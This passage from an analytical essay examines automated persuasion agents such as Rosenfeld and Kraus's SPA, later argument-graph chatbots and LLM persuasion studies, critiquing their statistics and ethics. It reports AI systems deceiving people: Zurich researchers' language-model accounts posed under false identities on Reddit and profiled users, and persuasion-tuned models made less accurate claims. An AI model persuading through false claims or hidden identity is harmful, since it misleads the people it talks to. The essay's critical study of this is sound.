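For the master's degree, Fisher's exact test on 4 of 15 against 1 of 15 gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.33, meaning that if the two agents were equally persuasive, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in three. A one-sided test, which checks only whether SPA is better, gives 0.16. For the snacks, the two-sided p-value is about 0.60. All of these are far above the usual threshold of 0.05. Fisher's test is conservative with small samples, but the less conservative chi-squared test still gives 0.14 for the master's degree. Pooling the two experiments, as if all the participants were different people, gives 7 of 30 against 2 of 30 and a two-sided p-value of about 0.15.

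SPA may well be better than the baseline. It did better both times, and a true difference between 27% and 7% would be large. But the experiment had 15 people in each group, and it would have needed about 60 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference.

The comparison with people has a different flaw, which is that the samples are so small that a test would miss most differences that exist. SPA and the students moved the same share of people on the master's degree, so a test finds no significant difference between them. But the counts are compatible with anything from SPA being about 20 percentage points worse than a fellow student to its being about 27 points better. The baseline agent moved only 1 of 15 people, while the students moved 15 of 56, yet Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.16, so by the same reasoning the baseline would also be "no worse than people". To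 show that SPA is no worse, Rosenfeld and Kraus needed to say in advance how large a shortfall they would tolerate and then collect enough data to rule out a larger one.

The human conversations also differed from SPA's. SPA pursued a single aim throughout, after 72 hours of planning, while the 56 students had each talked to another student whose own opinion could shift in the same conversation. Matching the effect of those conversations is a reasonable first goal for a program, but a person who had prepared to argue for one side would be a fairer comparison.

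### Later agents with argument graphs

Other researchers have since run larger experiments on the same idea. Hadoux and colleagues built an agent that argues about whether British universities should keep charging tuition fees of £9,000 a year, always taking the opposite side to the participant. Like SPA, it searches a tree of imaginary conversations, but it does so while the person waits, running 1,000 simulations in a few seconds.

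Rosenfeld and Kraus's model of the person being persuaded covers beliefs and concerns. They estimated belief by asking 80 people about each of 146 arguments. A concern is something an argument is about that matters to the person, such as student debt or fairness. For example, a professor stopped in the street by a hospital charity may believe that the hospital both funds cancer research and buys hearing equipment, but care more about the research. The agent used participants' answers to a short personality test and some questions about themselves to predict which concerns they would rank highest.

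The tailored agent talked to 126 people, and a baseline agent that picked its counterarguments at random talked to 119. Everyone rated their opinion before and after on a scale from −3 to 3. On average, opinions moved in the agent's favour by 0.162 with the tailored agent and 0.139 with the baseline. Hadoux and colleagues describe the gains as modest, but they call the tailored agent superior because its before-and-after change was statistically significant and the baseline's was not. That difference in significance doesn't show that the tailored agent was better, because two nearly equal changes can fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and these differed by only 0.023 on a scale spanning six points.

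Two of their other results matter more for SPA. With the tailored agent, 52% of people moved toward its position and 41% moved away. With the random agent, 49% moved toward its position and 37% moved away. Some of this movement is probably noise, since people rarely put a slider in exactly the same place twice. Even so, people moved away from the agent's position often enough that a model that treats initial belief as a floor leaves out a large part of what happens.

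They also looked separately at the conversations in which the agent had answered all of the person's arguments. Under all three semantics that Rosenfeld and Kraus had tested, the agent would clearly win these conversations. But people's opinions moved by only 0.165 on average with the tailored agent, and by slightly more, 0.203, with the random one.

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, found a gap between winning an argument by formal rules and persuading people in written debates as well. They scored 192 debates on British politics by a formal theory of dialogue and asked readers to judge excerpts from them. The nine language-model debaters took the top nine places with readers but did substantially worse under the formal rules, where the human debaters were competitive. The rules are a debatable measure of logic, though,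 because a debater wins only when the opponent concedes or withdraws their original claim, which means that someone who never does either cannot lose.

The best result for a persuader with an argument graph comes from Chalaguine and Hunter (2020), in *A Persuasive Chatbot using a Crowd-Sourced Argument Graph and Concerns*. Chalaguine, Hamilton and colleagues (2019) had found in *Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot* that information about people's concerns could make a chatbot more persuasive. The 2020 chatbot argued for keeping university fees, and people could type whatever they liked. It matched what they typed to the most similar of 1,288 arguments gathered from the public, then replied with a counterargument that addressed the same concern. When it found nothing suitable, it used one of seven default arguments that people had voted the best. A baseline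 version chose counterarguments without considering concerns.

Each version talked to 50 people. With the concern-matching chatbot, 23 people moved toward keeping the fees and one moved away. With the baseline, four moved toward keeping them and five moved away. Unlike SPA's lead, this difference is far too large to be explained by chance.

Matching concerns may still not fully explain the result. Chalaguine and Hunter trained the part that recognises concerns partly on the baseline's conversations, so the baseline's participants must have taken part first, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. On average, only five of the chatbot's twelve arguments came from the graph and the other seven were defaults, so five better-chosen arguments would have to account for nearly all of a very large effect. People found the concern-matching version's arguments more relevant (31 said so without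 reservation, against 21), but they felt no better understood. According to the survey *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (2024), Chalaguine and Hunter later built a similar chatbot on a much smaller graph and still obtained effective dialogues, which suggests the method does not need a large collection of arguments.

Weber, Janowski and colleagues (2020) cite SPA as an agent that learns what to say. Their paper, *Predicting persuasive effectiveness for multimodal behavior adaptation using bipolar weighted argument graphs*, is about how an agent says it. Their animated character presents arguments for and against visiting a hotel, choosing each at random from those connected to something it has already said. The listener marks each argument, after hearing it, as convincing, neutral or not convincing, and the character is meant to learn which facial expressions and gestures work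 best on that listener.

To learn this it needs a running estimate of the listener's opinion, and Weber and colleagues compute one from a graph with support and attack arrows. Their formula takes an average where SPA's adds up support. The value of an argument, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

eᵢ = (ωᵢ + the sum of its supporters' values + the sum of (1 − value) over its attackers) / (1 + the number of supporters and attackers),

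where ωᵢ is the listener's own verdict on the argument, or 0.5 if the character has not used it. Suppose a claim stands at 0.5 and the character offers one supporting argument, which the listener finds unconvincing. The supporter's value is 0, so the claim drops to (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. This model can therefore represent an argument that backfires, as SPA's cannot.

Weber and colleagues tested the estimate on 48 students, who each heard 43 arguments and then said whether they would like to visit the hotel. The model was right about 63% of the time when its confidence was at least 55%, and 87.5% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%. The reported percentages fit only one set of head-counts, 19 of 30 people for the lower figure and 7 of 8 for the higher. The experiment did not test persuasion, and the character's ability to adapt its expressions had been tried only on 1,000 simulated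 users.

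## Ethical questions about machines built to persuade

Rosenfeld and Kraus note in a footnote to their journal paper on suggesting arguments that an ethics board authorised all the experiments, and their full paper on SPA also reports approval. Neither paper discusses whether it is right to build a machine that changes people's minds, or who should be allowed to use one. Approval doesn't settle these questions, because an ethics board mainly considers how a study treats its participants.

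Rosenfeld and Kraus (2018) discuss ethical considerations in *Which Model Should I Use?*, the fifth chapter of their book *Predicting Human Decision-Making*, although the chapter is mostly about choosing a prediction method. In a talk with the same title as the book, Rosenfeld (2018) describes other researchers' shopping software that shows prices one at a time, with a delay between them. On one slide, he describes the approach as "capitalizing on these human biases", such as judging later prices against the first one seen. He doesn't discuss in the slides whether shoppers would object.

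SPA changed few minds, so most of the ethical questions have to come from the agents' designs. In 2016, those questions were largely about what later machines might do.

### How persuasive machines have become

Later machines do much better, though researchers disagree about how much. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) surveys experiments in politics, marketing, public health and charitable giving, and finds that programs built on language models often persuaded people as well as humans do, or better. But *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pools seven studies with 17,422 participants, finds no significant overall difference between models and people, though results vary widely between studies.

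One of the better-known experiments is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), in which 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4, and some opponents had basic personal data about the participant. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with the personal data was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time. The paper also reports this as an 81.2% increase in the odds of agreement, which sounds larger but is the same result, since 64.4 to 35.6 is about 1.81 to 1. Converted from odds to percentages, the confidence interval is about 56% to 72%.

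An earlier version, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), adds that GPT-4 without personal data also did better than people, but not significantly (p = 0.31). As with Hadoux and colleagues' agents, the contrast between the results with and without personal data doesn't show that the data made GPT-4 more persuasive.

A far larger study suggests that personal data matters less than people feared. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it which style of argument to use made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to information about the participant had a smaller effect than either. This conflicts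 with SPA's assumption that the right argument depends heavily on the person, but only partly, because any model that replies to what someone has just said is already adapting to them.

None of this compares machines with skilled human persuaders, and neither did SPA's experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) makes that comparison and finds that the AI was more persuasive.

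### Telling people what they are talking to

Rosenfeld and Kraus did not tell SPA's participants whether they would talk to a machine or a person. They wanted to avoid bias, which is a reasonable choice for an experiment. Someone who knows a program is arguing may discount everything it says, and the researchers wanted to compare arguments rather than attitudes to computers. The participants also knew they were in a study, and SPA did not have to pretend to be anyone.

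The ethical guidelines of the time allowed this. Stock, Guerini and Pianesi, in *Ethical Dilemmas for Adaptive Persuasion Systems*, treat Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's 1999 principles as the classical reference. Under one of them, designers should disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes unless doing so would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal. Keeping an experiment unbiased seems to be such a goal.

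The exception is much too broad outside the laboratory. Stock and colleagues cite evidence that telling people about the aims and effects of an influence strategy makes it less likely to work. If so, disclosure will tend to undermine any persuasion, and anyone who thinks their own goal is good can claim the exception.

Stock and colleagues asked 237 Americans in general terms about being persuaded by a machine, and 81% said it was morally unacceptable. But when the same people judged particular cases, this attitude made no difference to their answers. *Is it morally acceptable for a system to lie to persuade me?* (Guerini, Pianesi and Stock, 2014) describes in detail an earlier experiment with 124 Italian students, which also found no significant difference between a human persuader and a computer. Stock and colleagues conclude that the general objection is a prejudice with no role in how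 people assess real persuasive systems.

That conclusion goes too far. The cases were all versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In each, a stationmaster or a surveillance system shouts over an intercom, urging a bystander to act. Someone could approve of a computer doing that in an emergency and still object to one that argues with them about their career. The participants also always knew which kind of persuader they were judging, so the experiments didn't test how people feel when they don't know whether the persuader is a human or a machine.

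Starting in November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. They did not tell the users or moderators until the experiment was over. Some accounts claimed false identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Before some replies, a second model used the recipient's earlier posts to guess their age, gender, ethnicity and politics.

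In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the rate for human comments came from ordinary activity on the forum and not from a randomised comparison group. When the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, users were angry and Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers decided not to publish.

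Their defence was that nobody can measure persuasion in a natural setting after announcing the experiment, and that the public needs to know what these systems can do. One could add that the forum's users had asked for people to try to change their minds. This defence is stronger than it may seem, but it covers only the arguments. When an account is presented as a rape survivor's, readers treat that claim as testimony in support of the account's arguments. Users who agreed to hear opposing views had not agreed to be given false evidence. The forum's rules also required people to disclose comments written by AI.

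Not disclosing what SPA was is therefore much less serious than the Zurich deception. But most of what excused the experiment would not apply to a company that deployed SPA without telling anyone, because its customers would not know they were taking part in anything.

### True arguments and effective ones

SPA's planner will choose a false argument over a true one if the false one would raise the persuadee's final attitude more, because its reward does not depend on whether arguments are true.

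Argumentation theory offers no protection against false arguments. Whether an argument counts as "justified" depends only on the arrows between arguments in the graph, so a false statement that nothing attacks is justified. Rosenfeld and Kraus took the 40 arguments for the flu chats from debate sites and medical columns. One is that American health authorities recommend the vaccine for everyone over six months old, another is that the vaccine increases some people's risk of getting sick, and nothing in PRH's method treats the two differently.

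This was the right list for studying prediction, since a model of what people say about vaccines has to include the doubtful things they say. But an agent that suggests a doubtful claim to someone during an argument is helping to spread it.

Hunter says that persuasion "is not normative", meaning that an argument can persuade even if it is inconsistent, irrational or untrue. His example is the argument that homeopathy must have some basis because it has lasted so long. He adds that such arguments can fail with some audiences and may be morally and legally problematic.

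The best defence of SPA and PRH is that both choose arguments from a fixed list. Someone can read 40 arguments in a few minutes and remove the false ones, so that neither agent can state a falsehood, however its reward is defined. Few later systems have this protection. A language model writes its own arguments, so nobody can check them all in advance.

Hackenburg and colleagues and professional fact-checkers, using language models to help, assessed 466,769 claims from more than 91,000 conversations. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive worked largely by getting them to use more information. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the claims less accurate, even without instructions to lie. This is about what one would expect from a reward like SPA's if the agent weren't limited to a fixed list of arguments. The persuasive effect of more information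 also counts against Hunter's advice that a persuader should use only a few well-chosen arguments, at least for machines that can easily produce many facts.

People's moral intuitions are a weaker safeguard than one might hope. In the trolley experiment, Guerini and colleagues compared four messages: a plain argument, the same argument with a promise that Alex would be a hero, the same argument with a warning of lifelong guilt, and a lie. In the footbridge version, for instance, the lie was that the large man whom Alex must push would survive. These are the shares of judgements in which students found each message acceptable:

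| Message | Judged morally acceptable |
|---|---|
| Plain argument | 57% |
| Lie | 55% |
| Appeal to positive emotion | 37% |
| Appeal to negative emotion | 24% |

The American participants ranked the messages similarly. Stock and colleagues suggest that a liar takes responsibility for what follows, whereas a persuader who tells the truth leaves Alex responsible. That is plausible for a lie that spares someone a terrible choice, but it gives little support for lying about vaccines or university courses. The 2014 paper's title refers to lying "to persuade me", but the participants were judging a lie told to somebody else.

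Stock and colleagues want future systems to adapt to each person's moral attitudes. They sorted their American participants into three groups, and one group, 38% of the sample, was fairly tolerant of lies. Following the proposal strictly would justify lying to those people in particular. But they tolerated lies in an imagined emergency, which doesn't mean they consented to being lied to, and they can't tell a system to stop if they don't know it is lying.

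### Whose goal the agent serves

In the snack experiment, Rosenfeld and Kraus trained the same method to argue for either the cake or the energy bar. This is a scientific strength because it shows that the method doesn't depend on having the better case. It also means that the choice of goal lies entirely with whoever runs SPA, and nothing the persuadee says can change it.

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's best-known principle is a golden rule that designers should never try to persuade anyone of something they would not consent to be persuaded of themselves. SPA easily meets this standard, since Rosenfeld and Kraus, both academics, would presumably not mind being persuaded to pursue a master's degree, and most people would accept either snack. But a choice the designer would accept may still be bad for the listener. SPA receives the same reward for persuading a student whether a master's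 degree is a good choice for that student or an expensive mistake.

The defence of such machines is that many of their goals are good. Hunter lists uses such as helping people to drink less, manage diabetes, take vaccines, save money and stop texting while driving. He also includes starting or continuing a course of study, which would cover SPA's conversations about the master's degree. If a program persuaded even a small proportion of drivers to put their phones away, it would save lives, so refusing to build it would also do harm.

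Hunter's criterion, however, is a benefit to the people concerned "and/or to society", and the two can conflict. Rosenfeld's own work includes an agent that advises drivers on their car's climate control to reduce energy use, and Rosenfeld notes that the driver's goals and the system's partially conflict. The driver wants to be comfortable. Saving energy is a respectable aim, but the agent is still advising the driver for a purpose other than the driver's comfort.

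A designer might do better by borrowing from another project in the same talk, a system that Rosenfeld, Kraus and two colleagues built to recommend people to each other on a dating app. To take both people into account, it scores each match by combining how interested the user is likely to be with how likely the other person is to reply. SPA's reward has no comparable second term. Adding one would be mathematically simple but difficult in practice, because the program would need a model of what is good for the persuadee, and SPA models only what the persuadee believes.

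Another, more basic defence of SPA is that it gives reasons. People try to persuade each other with reasons every day, and they choose the ones that help their case. The listener is free to reject or answer a reason, as most of SPA's participants did. On this view, an agent that argues is much more respectful than a shop that relies on people's biases about prices.

This seems right, and it is a good reason to prefer SPA to software that influences people without their noticing. But the freedom to answer is worth less when one side is far better prepared. SPA had simulated thousands of conversations before it talked to anyone, and it has no incentive to mention anything that would hurt its case. In an ordinary argument between friends, each can be persuaded by the other and usually cares somewhat about how things turn out for the other, but SPA can't be persuaded and doesn't care how things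 turn out for the person it is talking to.

### Giving people arguments they already agree with

A subtler worry is that PRH could make people more confident in mistaken beliefs. Rosenfeld and Kraus believe that predicted arguments benefit users by strengthening their beliefs and opinions. They cite psychological work on people's search for validation and suggest that supportive arguments from an intelligent agent can provide it. But someone who is wrong about the flu vaccine would also enjoy hearing good arguments for their view, and would become more confident in it.

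Rosenfeld and Kraus had expected the agent that showed the least relevant arguments to enrich users' knowledge with another point of view. But only one of its 17 users reported a benefit, while every PRH user did. A company that chose between the two by customer satisfaction would have a clear incentive to choose PRH.

However, the comparison is not quite fair to opposing views, because the less popular agent's suggestions were irrelevant whichever side they favoured. None of the nine agents was designed to offer a good, relevant argument against the user's position, and people might have valued one. PRH also does not only reinforce the user's views, since its one suggestion based on relevance may not suit the user.

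It is uncertain whether any beliefs grew stronger, because neither the use of suggestions nor the reported benefit shows whether opinions changed. Helping people express what they already think has some value, since a shy or inarticulate person may have a good case and still lose the argument. But helping only one side, as in the PRH chats, may shift the disadvantage to the other. The researchers described these conversations as deliberations, in which people exchange views and try to reach some consensus, so a fuller test would have measured whether PRH made agreement easier or harder.

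### What European law would require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with some of these questions. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if the aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

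The ban would not apply to an agent that argued for cake, because the harm is trivial. The master's degree is a closer case, since a bad decision could cost a student a lot of money, but open argument with true reasons is hardly a manipulative technique. The ban would be much more likely to apply if an agent like SPA talked people with serious lung disease out of a flu vaccine using claims its operator knew were false. So the ban depends on both truth and harm, neither of which affects SPA's reward. It would not stop an agent from persuading people with honest but one-sided arguments, whoever benefits.

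Article 50 requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI by the start of the interaction, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Under the Act's timetable, this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A commercial version of SPA therefore could not leave people to guess whether they were dealing with an AI, as the experiment did. Unlike the 1999 principles, the article has no exception when disclosure would make the persuasion less effective.

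The Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so a laboratory experiment like Rosenfeld and Kraus's would probably fall outside both articles and remain a matter for ethics boards.

The duty in Article 50 is also narrow. A chatbot that sells energy bars must make clear that it is a machine, but this article doesn't require it to reveal that someone trained it to sell them, which the customer might find more useful to know. The duty would do little about PRH, because the user already knows about the agent and the other person in the chat is talking to a human. That person is probably not interacting directly with an AI, even if a program supplied most of the arguments.
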